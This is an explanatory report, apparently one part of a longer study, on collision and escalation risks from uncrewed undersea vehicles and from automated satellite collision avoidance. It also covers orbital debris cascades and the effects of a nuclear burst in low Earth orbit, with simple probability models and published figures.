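A partial solution would be for UUVs on unclassified surveys to broadcast their positions while submarines listen silently and keep clear. Only the survey vehicles would reveal their positions, and they have little need for secrecy. But the vehicles most likely to surprise a submarine crew are those whose owners want them hidden, and other vessels would still have to detect these with sensors. An enemy could also broadcast false positions to make a UUV change course, so the messages would need authentication.

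### Armed vehicles and missile submarines

On 13 September 2026 the Royal Navy's Excalibur, a 12-metre UUV, launched an American Mk 48 torpedo at a test range in Scotland. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reports that the British government called it the first launch of a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel by Britain or the United States. The Mk 48 is designed to sink both ships and submarines.

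In the trial, engineers used an exercise torpedo to test the mechanical, electrical and software connections between the weapon and the vehicle. Barrett (2026), in *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*, calls it "still just a proof of concept". The trial is not evidence that Excalibur can find a target or decide to attack one.

Until recently, a submarine crew that detected a large UUV could treat it as a nuisance or a surveillance vehicle. Now it might carry a weapon that covers five kilometres in under six minutes at 28 knots, and the Mk 48 torpedo can go faster. A crew unsure whether the vehicle is armed therefore has a reason to shoot first.

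According to *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026), the follow-on programme, Project Cutlass, will use Anduril's Dive-XL and deal with command and control as well as tactics. These arrangements for command will matter more for safety than the launch did, because the Dive-XL can travel thousands of kilometres without surfacing. If a person has to approve the target while the vehicle is at sea, it must be in contact at that moment, which makes it easier to detect. If the approval is given before departure, it may be impossible to withdraw that approval later.

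Waterspace management is meant to prevent accidents, but it could also add a danger. Planners who have cleared an area of friendly submarines may let an armed UUV treat any submarine it finds there as hostile. This is safe as long as the UUV's position estimate is accurate. Under this rule, a navigation error that would be harmless on a survey, such as an undetected drift of five kilometres into a friendly submarine's area, would lead the UUV to attack its own side.

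Following a missile submarine is risky even if the UUV is unarmed. These submarines are meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which they can do only if the enemy does not know where they are. A government that finds a UUV following one may suspect that someone is preparing to destroy the submarine. An attack on a satellite that nuclear forces rely on can raise the same fear.

In March 1993 the American attack submarine USS Grayling hit a Russian missile submarine that it was tracking in the Barents Sea. Both returned to port, and officers aboard each could explain to their superiors what they had been doing. A navy might accept more risk with an uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV), since it would lose only a machine, but the crew of the submarine being tracked would be in as much danger as if a crewed submarine were following them.

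### How likely a collision is

The one publicly recorded UUV strike on a crewed submarine was a deliberate Ukrainian attack on a Russian Kilo-class submarine, using a vehicle called Sub Sea Baby. Rafidiarimanda mentions it as a wartime precedent. No accidental collision between a UUV and a crewed submarine is widely known, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. Navies say little about submarines, and a crew might mistake a small UUV for debris, as the French commander did with a submarine 150 metres long.

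There is a good argument that the risk is low. UUVs are small, submarines are few and the ocean is enormous. A simple model puts a number on it. If both vessels wander at random and neither takes avoiding action, the chance of a collision is roughly:

P ≈ A × v × t / V

A is the area the submarine presents to an approaching object, v is the average speed of one vessel relative to the other, t is the time they spend in the same water and V is the volume of that water. Suppose A is 2,000 square metres, v is 2.5 metres per second and t is a 70-day patrol. If both vessels could be anywhere in the top 300 metres of the Atlantic, P is about one in 850,000, which is very close to Willett's figure.

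If both vessels are in a patrol area 100 kilometres square, V is about 8,500 times smaller and P rises to about one in 100. With ten UUVs in the area, P approaches one in ten. These figures overstate the risk in real operations, since few UUVs would stay for 70 days and some would detect the submarine and avoid it. But the vast-ocean argument applies only to vessels spread across the ocean, and submarines and the UUVs that look for them concentrate in smaller areas. According to parliamentary answers that the Acronym Institute collected, the British defence ministry had judged the risk of one of its missile submarines hitting a foreign nuclear submarine to be "extremely low" before HMS Vanguard collided with the French submarine Le Triomphant in February 2009.

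For friendly vehicles, much of the remaining risk looks avoidable. A submerged UUV can lose track of its horizontal position, but it can measure its depth accurately from water pressure. Separate depth bands would therefore protect UUVs and submarines even when a UUV drifts out of its area, unless the water is too shallow for two bands or a fault makes the UUV sink or rise. Rival navies have no agreement to separate their vehicles by depth, and a UUV following a submarine has to match the submarine's depth.

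## Satellites that depend on constant collision avoidance

Separate depth bands can keep a UUV clear of a submarine, but satellites in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground) have no equally simple protection. Thousands of them share a few altitudes, and two circular orbits at the same altitude almost always cross. The satellites cannot stop, and they travel at about 7.6 kilometres per second, so two that meet typically approach each other at around 10 kilometres per second.

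Unlike a parked robot, a broken-down satellite is therefore not in a safe state. It keeps circling through the traffic until drag from the thin upper air brings it down. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that a Starlink satellite that failed in June at an altitude of about 460 kilometres would take nearly ten months to come down. Starlink is the internet constellation that also carries video for some of Ukraine's ground robots. Until the satellite falls, other operators have to steer around it.

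### How the avoidance cycle works

Satellite operators avoid collisions by repeating a series of steps, which NASA describes in a handbook:

1. Radars and telescopes measure where objects are. The US military's catalogue covers tracked objects larger than about 10 centimetres.
2. Software predicts each object's path and estimates how far off the prediction might be. Operators add predictions for their own satellites, including planned manoeuvres.
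3. A screening service compares the paths, usually for the next seven days, and lists every conjunction, or predicted close approach.
4. The operator calculates the probability of a collision at each conjunction.
5. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the operator plans a small change of orbit and submits the new path for screening, in case it leads to another conjunction.
6. The satellite fires its thrusters. Its old predicted path no longer applies, so the operator publishes a new one and the cycle starts again.

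AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), which SpaceX, Amazon Leo, Eutelsat and Iridium signed, recommends manoeuvring at a collision risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 and reducing the risk to about 3 in a million. The new path should also be free of dangerous conjunctions for the following 48 hours, unless the operator is willing to manoeuvre again. One satellite's manoeuvre can force another to move, a feedback loop of the kind on Perrow's list.

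### Why bad data can look like safety

The fourth step depends heavily on the quality of the predictions. For two objects that pass each other quickly, a simplified formula for the collision probability is:

P ≈ A / (2πσ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the predicted miss distance, σ is the uncertainty in the objects' relative position, and A is the collision cross-section, the area around one object that the centre of the other must enter for them to hit. Suppose A is 300 square metres and the prediction is a miss by 200 metres:

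| Uncertainty, σ | Calculated probability |
|---|---|
| 50 metres | 1 in 160,000 |
| 150 metres | 1 in 1,100 |
| 2 kilometres | 1 in 84,000 |

With good tracking data, the operator can see that the objects will probably miss. With worse data, the collision probability for the same pass exceeds the usual threshold, and the satellite may move unnecessarily. With very bad data, the probability drops below the threshold again, but only because the objects' positions are so uncertain. A low probability can therefore mean either a safe pass or poor tracking. NASA advises operators to check the data before they act on the probability, because a manoeuvre based on bad data can make a collision more likely.

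### Signal delay, gaps in contact and the wait for screening

Radio delay matters little for collision avoidance, either for a satellite 550 kilometres overhead or for one in geostationary orbit, 35,800 kilometres up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. A signal takes about two thousandths of a second to reach the lower satellite and about an eighth of a second to reach the higher one.

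A ground station can stay in contact with a geostationary satellite all the time, but it can reach one at 550 kilometres for at most about 12 minutes per pass, and the next pass may be hours away. Operators shorten these gaps by using more ground stations or relaying messages through other satellites. They can also send commands for the satellite to carry out at a set time. A satellite can therefore work for years without constant contact, as a UUV can for days. But trackers can usually find a silent satellite, whereas the owner of a silent UUV may not know where it is.

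The longest routine delay comes from screening. SpaceX reports that the US military's screening runs every eight hours. A satellite at 550 kilometres circles the Earth five times in that period. NASA gives the example of an operator who at noon submits a prediction based on the satellite's position at the previous midnight. If screening then takes eight hours and analysis another two, the data are 22 hours old before anyone decides what to do.

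Newer screening services are much faster. Since May 2025, a US civil system has let operators submit a path at any time and receive results within two to five minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*. This removes most of the wait for screening, but the accuracy of the results is still limited by the latest tracking data.

### The European satellite that had to move in 2019

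In late August 2019, American tracking data showed that the European Space Agency's (ESA) wind-measuring satellite Aeolus might collide with SpaceX's Starlink 44 about a week later, at 11:02 UTC on 2 September. ESA contacted SpaceX on 28 August, and SpaceX replied within a day that it had no plans to move its satellite (ESA 2019). The risk of collision at that point was about 1 in 50,000, according to Quartz.

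On Thursday evening the collision risk passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and by Sunday it was around 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said in a statement quoted by Futurism that a bug in its on-call paging system kept its operator from seeing the later messages. ESA sent commands to move Aeolus.

Aeolus fired its thrusters three times between 10:14 and 10:18 on Monday, half an orbit before the conjunction, to pass 350 metres higher. This changed its speed by only about 10 centimetres per second. The same push one minute before the conjunction would have shifted the satellite by about six metres. In practice, operators therefore have to act well before the predicted collision.

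Controllers could not confirm that Aeolus was unharmed until it made contact about half an hour after the conjunction. If the burns had failed, controllers would have found out too late to try again.

Despite the emails and the paging bug, ESA had plenty of slack, with more than three days between the risk crossing its threshold and the predicted collision. ESA also knew from the earlier exchange that Starlink 44 would stay on its expected path. Missing a message and leaving a satellite alone is much less dangerous than reading the message and moving the satellite without telling anyone.

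### More manoeuvres than people can review

Starlink now has more than 10,000 satellites. In a July 2026 filing, SpaceX reported that they made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from 1 December 2025 to 31 May 2026, or one every 76 seconds on average. The newer satellites each made about 46 manoeuvres a year and the older ones about 36.

Reviewing the manoeuvres at 15 minutes each would require about 12 people on duty day and night, according to the earlier rule for queues, r × s. Covering those posts would take about 50 full-time staff, without allowing for holidays or bursts of conjunctions. Starlink satellites instead use an automated onboard system.

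SpaceX's caution increases the number of manoeuvres. Its satellites move when the collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times lower than the usual 1 in 10,000. All three versions of the 200-metre pass in the table would trigger a Starlink manoeuvre, but only one would at the usual threshold. SpaceX also does most of the moving when its satellites come close to those of other operators. It says other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months, excluding cases covered by agreements to share responsibility.

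The 207,152 manoeuvres therefore measure the software's workload rather than the number of near misses, and they are of little use for comparing Starlink with other fleets. The total rose 39% from the previous six months, for which Bela gives a figure of 148,696 in *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink*.

The small risk that remains after each manoeuvre also adds up. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, puts it at about one in a million per manoeuvre (quoted in Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). Starlink could reach a million manoeuvres by June 2027. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision over that many manoeuvres is about 63%.

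That estimate looks too high, because Starlink satellites start to move at a risk below one in a million. AIAA recommends that a manoeuvre reduce the risk to about a thirtieth of the threshold that triggers it, which for Starlink would be 1 in 100 million. A million manoeuvres would then leave a total risk of about 1%. But this figure assumes the calculated probabilities are right. Tommaso Sgobba, who heads an international space safety association, told Pultarova that they are highly inaccurate because nobody can predict changes in air drag well, and that satellites are often "dodging ghosts".

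SpaceX's failures support the concern about data. In 22 cases, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres, a satellite did not reduce the risk as much as intended. Poor or late predictions of the other object's path caused 19 of them. Five of these involved a single object, RBSP A, a defunct NASA science satellite that has long booms and is hard to track.

The other three failures happened when Space-Track, the US military's website for collision warnings, went down and the warnings arrived too late. Operators around the world rely on this website, so an outage is a possible common-mode failure. Twenty-two failures are few, and at Starlink's threshold most of them probably carried little risk. But faster software on the satellites would not have prevented them, because the software lacked good information.

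### How two automated operators can move into each other's path

Suppose two satellites are due to collide and each has avoidance software. The first plans to climb 300 metres, checks this against the second's published path and finds that they will miss each other. The second does the same. Both climb 300 metres and are again due to collide, much like a submarine and a UUV that both dive to avoid each other.

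The next screening will detect the conflict if both operators publish their new paths early, but a screening eight hours away may come too late.

NASA therefore wants operators to publish automated manoeuvres early enough for others to check them before the satellites carry them out. It also recommends screening newly submitted paths against each other in near real time. Giving notice sacrifices some of the speed of automation but adds slack. Two satellites that maintain nearly the same orbit always face this danger, and their operators have to coordinate every manoeuvre.

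Right-of-way rules also help. NASA says that a satellite climbing to or descending from its working orbit should give way to those already in place. AIAA is more flexible, giving the operator already in place more say in who moves, because the operator of a highly automated fleet may prefer to do the avoiding itself.

When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually divides responsibility for avoiding a collision by time, which it calls "time-domain deconfliction". The other operator is responsible until a handover time, for example 24 hours before the closest approach, and Starlink is responsible after that. While one operator is responsible, it can plan on the other's satellite not maneuvering, so the two don't have to contact each other each time.

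This also provides a backup. If each operator failed to avoid one conjunction in 100, and the failures were independent, both would fail in only one in 10,000. The failures would not be independent if both operators relied on the same wrong prediction, or on Space-Track during an outage. The operators must agree to the arrangement in advance, and SpaceX can do this only with operators willing to talk to it.

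### Satellites whose operators share no data

In late 2025 a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from a satellite whose operator published no predictions of its path. Five hours before the closest approach, the other satellite manoeuvred, and the expected distance fell to about 60 metres. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes how the company detected the change using star trackers, the cameras that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. The Starlink satellite reacted within an hour of the detection. With screening every eight hours, the next results might not have arrived until after the satellites had passed each other.

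SpaceX adds that a requirement for human approval might also have prevented the satellite from moving in time. This is less convincing, because if the software needed only one of the five hours, a person could have spent 15 minutes on the decision with hours to spare. People cannot approve every manoeuvre because there is one every 76 seconds, but they could review a few unusual ones if the software picked them out.

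Newly launched satellites can also cause surprises, because trackers can take from a day to several weeks to catalogue them, and screening may miss them until then. SpaceX attributes three of its 22 failures to satellites from a single Chinese launch on 10 December 2025. Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported that a Chinese spacecraft passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite that month. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026) describes a December scare in which a Chinese satellite manoeuvred without notice. The two articles may describe the same event. It matters which account is right, because faster cataloguing would help with a new satellite but not with an unannounced manoeuvre.

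SpaceX complains in its filing that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predictions nor contact details. It also describes operators who stop uploading predictions for long periods, understate the uncertainty, or publish physically impossible paths. Some predictions show a satellite in a stable circular orbit falling back to Earth.

Yaogan-36 04C, a Chinese government satellite, caused 1,057 Starlink manoeuvres, placing it among the ten objects that caused the most. Western analysts generally regard the Yaogan series as military reconnaissance satellites. The list is not proof of bad behaviour, since four of the ten objects belong to Satellogic, a commercial imaging company, and all ten together account for only 6.5% of the manoeuvres. Bela reports that the Chinese side also has safety complaints about Starlink.

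NASA dismisses the argument that predicted paths contain valuable commercial secrets. The military objection to sharing them is harder to dismiss, because an enemy who knows a reconnaissance satellite's planned manoeuvres can work out when it will be overhead and hide. The United States leaves many of its classified satellites out of its public catalogue.

Some military satellites approach others on purpose. In early 2020 the Russian satellite Kosmos 2542 adjusted its orbit to follow an American reconnaissance satellite, at times coming within about 160 kilometres. The avoidance cycle is designed for operators who both want to stay apart, and the probability formula accounts for uncertainty in the other object's path but not for deliberate pursuit. If a satellite's software moves it away from a follower, the follower can move after it. The same loop can occur between a submarine and a UUV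 pursuing it, but each round uses fuel that the satellite cannot easily replace.

If satellites dodge at a very low threshold of collision risk, an enemy could force many of them to waste fuel by repeatedly making small manoeuvres near the fleet, without intending to hit any of them. Raising the threshold would save fuel but increase the risk of a collision.

### How the CRASH Clock works

*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) presents the CRASH Clock, the expected time to a possible collision in low Earth orbit if all manoeuvres stopped. The calculation extends the earlier one for a UUV and a submarine wandering through the same water.

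A satellite with collision cross-section A, moving at speed v relative to the others, sweeps through a volume A × v every second. If there are n satellites per unit of volume, it will hit n × A × v of them per second on average. A region of volume V contains n × V satellites, so the rate for the whole region is:

Γ = ½ × n² × A × v × V

The factor of one half avoids counting each collision twice. The expected time to a collision is τ = 1/Γ. Because n is squared, doubling the number of satellites in the same region cuts this time to a quarter.

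The relative speed depends on the angle θ between two satellites' directions of travel. If both orbit at speed v₀, it is:

v = v₀ × √(2 × (1 − cos θ))

The relative speed of two satellites is zero when they move in the same direction and twice their orbital speed, v₀, when they meet head-on. For randomly oriented orbits, the average is 4/3 of v₀, or about 10 kilometres per second at an altitude of 550 kilometres.

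Thiele and colleagues apply this to a busy shell 30 kilometres thick at that altitude, with about 2 satellites in every 10 million cubic kilometres. They take A as 300 square metres, so they count a possible collision whenever the centres of two satellites pass within about 10 metres of each other. A single satellite would go about 53 years before hitting another, but the shell holds roughly 3,600 satellites, so the expected time to the first collision among them is about 11 days.

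For the full clock, they divide low Earth orbit into shells one kilometre thick, calculate separate rates for satellites, rocket bodies and debris, and add them up. If collisions occur at random, the chance of at least one within a time t is:

P = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

These are the results for four dates, with the 2022 value from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock*:

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within a day |
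|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| 1 January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| 25 June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| 4 May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The clock's value of 2.5 days is an average, so an operator cannot treat it as a guaranteed safe period. With that average, the chance of a possible collision reaches 50% after about 1.7 days. In one simulation using the June 2025 orbits, a piece of debris passed within 30 metres of a satellite in the first three hours.

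### How far to trust the clock

The values depend heavily on what counts as a collision. Thiele and colleagues chose 10 metres because many satellites have long solar panels. A Starlink V2 mini is about 29 metres across, and two that lost control of their orientation could hit each other even if their centres passed several metres apart. But many passes within 10 metres would do no damage. Using smaller cross-sections based on average satellite areas raises the June 2025 clock from 5.5 days to 23. If the same ratio held in May 2026, that month's clock would have been about ten days instead of 2.5.

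The downward trend is more reliable. The clock fell roughly thirtyfold between 2018 and 2025 with either set of cross-sections, from 701 days to 23 with the smaller ones and from 164 to 5.5 with the larger ones. According to Gizmodo, the first version of the method gave 2.8 days for June 2025, and the researchers then revised it in response to feedback.

The formula assumes that satellites are scattered at random within each shell, but operators arrange constellations to keep their own satellites apart. This arrangement might last for a while after a sudden loss of control and delay the first collision. Thiele and colleagues checked the assumption by simulating the actual orbits. The formula predicted a pass within one kilometre every 36 seconds, and the simulation produced one every 44 seconds. For passes within 100 metres, the formula predicted one every 60 minutes and the simulation produced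 one every 42 minutes. These results support the method well at those distances, though the simulation left out air drag and did not directly test the rate of passes within 10 metres.

The clock also does not measure how likely operators are to lose control, the risk on an ordinary day when they are still manoeuvring, or when debris would begin to multiply by itself. It leaves out objects too small to track. It is closest to T(effect) in the intervention window, applied to all of low Earth orbit at once. Operators would have to subtract from it the time they needed to restore tracking, communications and control.

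A solar storm could last for much of that time. Storms heat and expand the upper atmosphere, which increases drag on many satellites at once. Over three days in May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred to maintain their orbits, and Thiele and colleagues say this made conjunctions very hard to assess. In such conditions, predicted positions can be wrong by several kilometres. As the 200-metre example showed, uncertainty that large can push the calculated collision probability below the usual threshold even when two satellites are about to pass very close. Operators would then not know which satellites to move, even though the satellites could still manoeuvre.

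A failure at one company could be nearly as serious. In June 2025, the expected time to a possible collision without manoeuvres was about six days for collisions involving a Starlink satellite, compared with 5.5 days for all objects. If a faulty update disabled the avoidance software on every Starlink satellite, other operators with good predictions and enough fuel could still steer around them, but nobody else could keep the Starlink satellites from hitting one another.

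## Orbital debris and damage that cannot be undone

Perrow's idea of tight coupling covers both how fast a failure spreads and how hard it is to make up for what was lost, and in orbit the two can differ greatly. A jammer can cut off a satellite at once, but the link returns when the jamming stops. Debris can take decades to do its damage, and people have no practical way to clean most of it up. If a faulty software update stopped SpaceX's satellites from avoiding each other, the company could probably correct it within days, but nobody could collect the fragments of any that had collided in the meantime.

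### How one collision can lead to more

Kessler and Cour-Palais (1978), in *Collision frequency of artificial satellites*, described how debris could multiply on its own. When two satellites collide and break up, each fragment raises the chance of another collision, and a belt of debris grows around the Earth. This process later became known as the Kessler syndrome.

Air drag works against this process by bringing fragments down. Whether debris multiplies depends on how many satellites the fragments hit before they fall:

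R = N × n × A × v × T

- R is the average number of further breakups that one breakup causes.
- N is the number of fragments heavy enough to break up another satellite.
- n × A × v is the rate at which one fragment hits satellites, as in the CRASH Clock calculation, except that A is now the collision cross-section of a satellite and a fragment.
- T is the time a fragment spends among the satellites before it falls.

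If R is below 1, the chain dies out. If R is above 1, breakups become more and more frequent for as long as operators keep replacing the satellites they lose.

In *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (2025), Lewis and Kessler used a fuller version of this calculation to estimate that a satellite's breakup produces about 112 fragments heavy enough to break up another satellite of the same mass. At orbital speeds, a 0.6-kilogram fragment can destroy a 750-kilogram satellite.

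If satellites in the busy shell around 550 kilometres cannot dodge, a fragment there has roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of hitting one each year, given Lewis and Kessler's values for A (18 square metres) and v (7.5 kilometres per second). Together, the 112 fragments would cause one more breakup about every ten years, so R reaches 1 only if they stay in the shell that long.

Each step in the chain therefore takes years. Thiele and colleagues say that runaway growth takes decades to centuries to develop, and the experts Aerospace America interviewed agreed. The film *Gravity* shortens this to about 90 minutes. The record so far also fits a slow process. In *The Kessler Syndrome* (2010), Kessler, Johnson and colleagues counted only four known accidental collisions between catalogued objects, only one of which was violent enough to produce debris that would feed a cascade.

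### Why altitude decides how long fragments stay

The air at 800 kilometres is typically tens of times thinner than at 500, so the same fragment sinks tens of times more slowly. Four breakups show the effect:

| Event | Altitude | Tracked fragments | How long they stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| American test, 1985 | 525 km | 285 | All fell within about 15 years |
| Chinese test, 2007 | 860 km | about 3,500 | Many for decades or centuries |
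| Iridium–Cosmos collision, 2009 | 780 km | about 2,400 | Many for decades or centuries |
| Russian test, 2021 | 485 km | over 1,500 | Most fell within several years |

In the three tests, each country destroyed one of its own satellites with an anti-satellite weapon. The 2009 collision was an accident between a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, and a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251. They hit each other over Siberia at about 11.5 kilometres per second, in the first collision between two intact objects in orbit. According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025), the Chinese test and this collision together more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 kilometres.

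The count for the Russian test is the least certain. It comes from Orbital Intel's *space debris tracker*, an anonymous website, though eoPortal's *orbital debris* also reports thousands of pieces. Most of the fragments were short-lived, but two months after the test they began to produce surges of close approaches to working satellites, in some cases tens of thousands in a week.

Fragments in high orbits also become a problem for lower orbits, because they pass through those orbits on the way down. For many decades, debris from the Chinese test will be sinking through the altitudes that Starlink uses. Lewis and Kessler conclude that, for satellites at a given altitude, a collision above them matters more than one below.

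### Which orbits have passed the threshold

Lewis and Kessler distinguish two thresholds. Above the lower one, the number of fragments rises but eventually levels off, while above the higher "runaway" threshold, the number keeps rising as long as operators maintain the same number of intact objects. In March 2025, the number of satellites and rocket stages in orbit exceeded the lower threshold at all altitudes between 420 and 1,000 kilometres. It was at or above the runaway threshold from 520 to 620 kilometres, and well above it from 620 to 1,000 kilometres.

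That calculation assumed that no satellite can dodge. Lewis and Kessler knew this was a simplification, but thought the benefit of avoidance manoeuvres was too uncertain to include. In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) now says the 2025 result was probably too pessimistic, because much of the population it covered was Starlink.

His new model assumes that working satellites can dodge collisions and that each constellation is alone in orbit. Both assumptions lower the estimated risk, yet six of the 16 constellations he examined could still exceed the runaway threshold, including China's Guowang and SpaceX's proposed Starmind, a fleet of a million orbital data centres. Three more could exceed the lower threshold.

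In these results, altitude matters more than the number of satellites. Eutelsat OneWeb's 637 satellites, at about 1,200 kilometres, exceed the lower of the two thresholds, while a planned Starlink service with 15,000 satellites exceeds neither. For one type of satellite, the runaway threshold is about 40,000 satellites at 700 kilometres, but at 1,800 kilometres both thresholds are below eight.

Satellites also lose the ability to avoid collisions when they stop working. ESA (2026) simulated the next 200 years, with constellation satellites avoiding collisions for as long as they were active. Debris in low Earth orbit increased even with no further launches, because the dead objects already there kept colliding. If launches and disposal continued as they do now, the collision rate grew exponentially.

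Kessler and colleagues argue that a weapons test brings forward the growth in debris but does not trigger a cascade, because the eventual number of fragments depends on how many intact objects remain in orbit. By the same reasoning, removing dead satellites and rocket stages before they are hit can still prevent much of the damage. Kessler and colleagues calculated that removing five well-chosen objects a year would keep the catalogue from growing, provided that 90% of new satellites and rocket stages left orbit within 25 years of finishing their work.

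That estimate predates the large constellations, so the number needed today may be higher. Compliance is also patchy. ESA finds that only 57% of the satellites heavier than a tonne that have finished their missions since 2020 will leave low Earth orbit within 25 years.

### What a nuclear burst would do

A nuclear weapon could disable satellites much faster than debris could. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device, Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The radiation it left behind damaged satellites in orbit and others launched later. In 2024 the American government said Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Russia denied that it planned to put nuclear weapons in space, but vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on doing so.

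Petersen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit*, modelled a one-megaton burst 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic, off Brazil. They applied it to the 13,306 objects, almost all of them satellites, that were in low Earth orbit on 14 January 2026. The damage develops in stages:

1. X-rays from the burst disable satellites in direct view within about 2,400 kilometres, which is 2.9% of the total.
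2. Radioactive material from the bomb gives off electrons. The Earth's magnetic field traps nearly half of them in a belt around the planet.
3. Satellites pass through the belt again and again, and the radiation dose builds up until their electronics fail.
4. The dead satellites can no longer dodge, so collisions increase.
5. Drag gradually brings down those in lower orbits.

In the central case, 25% of the satellites fail within one day, 78% within three days and 98% within a week. A satellite that stayed in the most intense part of the belt would reach the assumed limit in about 22 minutes. Most last for days because they spend only a small part of each orbit there.

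The model then predicts about three collisions in the first 15 days, 19 in the first year and 20 within two years. Without the burst, it predicts about one in the first year. The burst itself breaks up hardly anything, so nearly all the new debris comes from satellites that were intact but out of control.

After that, drag starts to clear the disabled satellites. About 5,600 remain after one year, 3,200 after two and 2,100 after ten. From the third year to the tenth, the model's expected number of collisions is six after a burst and ten without one, because the burst has left fewer satellites to hit. The expected total over the decade is still higher after a burst, at 26 collisions compared with 12 without one.

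Orbit would be emptier by then but might still be unusable. Electrons from Starfish Prime lasted for several years, so replacement satellites could fail from radiation even at altitudes where the wrecks had gone. About 3,900 new fragments of at least 10 centimetres would remain after ten years. Petersen and colleagues think that collisions among the higher objects could lead to runaway growth in debris over a century or more, but their simulation stops too early to show it.

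### How much depends on the assumptions

The number of satellites lost in the first week depends on how much radiation they can take and how many electrons the bomb supplies. Petersen and colleagues tried two tolerances, measured in kilorads of absorbed dose, and three electron supplies:

| Tolerance | Electron supply | Disabled after 7 days | Disabled after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kilorads | Low | 67% | 99% |
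| 40 kilorads | Central | 98% | 99.8% |
| 40 kilorads | High | 99% | 99.9% |
| 120 kilorads | Low | 12% | 90% |
| 120 kilorads | Central | 72% | 99% |
| 120 kilorads | High | 98% | 99.8% |

The one-week figure is therefore much less certain than the one-month figure. The high supply is a deliberately extreme case in which radioactive material stays above the atmosphere for six months.

The tolerances are averages, which hide the difference between civilian and military satellites. The 40-kilorad figure combines civilian satellites, which can take 10 kilorads, with military satellites, which make up a tenth of the fleet and can take 300. If the fleet were really split this way, the civilian satellites would fail sooner than in the model, and many of the military ones would probably outlast the first week. The total loss by then might be nearer 90% than 98%, and the survivors would be the satellites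 that commanders most wanted to keep.

Petersen and colleagues also chose a location where a burst produces one of the most intense belts. The same burst near the magnetic equator over parts of the Indian Ocean or Indonesia would leave no lasting belt, because the electrons would drift into the atmosphere over the South Atlantic, where the magnetic field is weak. An attacker who understood this could choose the worst location, but a burst at a random point would often do less harm.

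A smaller bomb takes longer to disable the satellites. If they can tolerate 40 kilorads, a 100-kiloton bomb causes 11% to fail within a week, 87% within a month and 99% within a year. With a 10-kiloton bomb, 92% fail within a year at that tolerance, but only 19% fail if they can tolerate 120 kilorads.

The collision figures vary even more. They range from 16 to 88 over ten years, depending on the assumed size of the satellites. If the upper atmosphere stayed as thin as it is when the Sun is quiet, drag would remove far fewer wrecks and the total would reach 477. Petersen and colleagues include that case only to show how much the total depends on drag, since solar activity rises and falls over about 11 years.

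The model leaves out launches after the burst and all impacts by debris smaller than 10 centimetres. Leaving out the smaller debris probably makes the results too optimistic. According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026), about 100 million millimetre-sized pieces are in orbit, and only about 50,000 pieces are large enough to track. A millimetre-sized piece can puncture a fuel tank or damage a battery, and operators cannot detect it in advance.

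### Whether space warfare is tightly coupled

People who call space warfare tightly coupled often have a chain reaction of debris in mind, but that is the slowest kind of damage:

| Cause | How fast the damage spreads | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | At once | Until the jamming stops |
| Missile strike at 500 km | To the target at once, to others over months | Years |
| Missile strike at 850 km | To the target at once, to others over years | Decades to centuries |
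| Nuclear burst in the central case | Days | Years or longer |
| Cascade of collisions | Decades to centuries | Until people or drag remove enough objects |

The nuclear burst is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. One belt of radiation reaches nearly every satellite, causing a common-mode failure, and replacements would have to fly through the same belt. Half the satellites fail within 1.9 days. Operators could use that time to move data and users to other systems, but they could hardly clear the orbits, because many constellations use electric thrusters that are too weak to bring a satellite down from 550 kilometres in two days. Once the satellites are dead, the first collisions follow within about two weeks, and nobody can prevent them.

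The cascade is loosely coupled by comparison. Its intervention window is positive by decades, which is enough time to develop spacecraft that remove wrecks, agree on who pays for them and try again if the first design fails. The danger is that nobody will use this time, because each year's delay does little visible harm and most of the operators who leave dead satellites behind won't have to avoid the fragments themselves.

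Both kinds of damage are irreversible, and the decision that causes them may take only minutes. A missile reaches 500 kilometres within minutes of launch, and a bomb already in orbit could explode without warning. People therefore have to prevent a mistaken attack before launch, even if its consequences would unfold slowly.

Whether damage can be undone affects which decisions commanders can leave to software. If a program jams the wrong satellite, the harm lasts only until someone notices and switches it off, although even a short interruption could be dangerous if the satellite was being used to detect missiles. If a program orders a missile strike at 850 kilometres, the mistake cannot be corrected afterwards. The rule that a person must authorise such a strike should still apply even though the consequences unfold slowly, over decades.

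### Weapons that leave no debris

Besides jamming a satellite, an attacker can use a laser to dazzle its camera briefly or, at higher power, burn out the sensor permanently. Microwaves can damage its electronics, and an intruder in its control network can lock out the owner. None of these methods produces a cloud of fragments, so they look much safer for other users of space than breaking the satellite apart.

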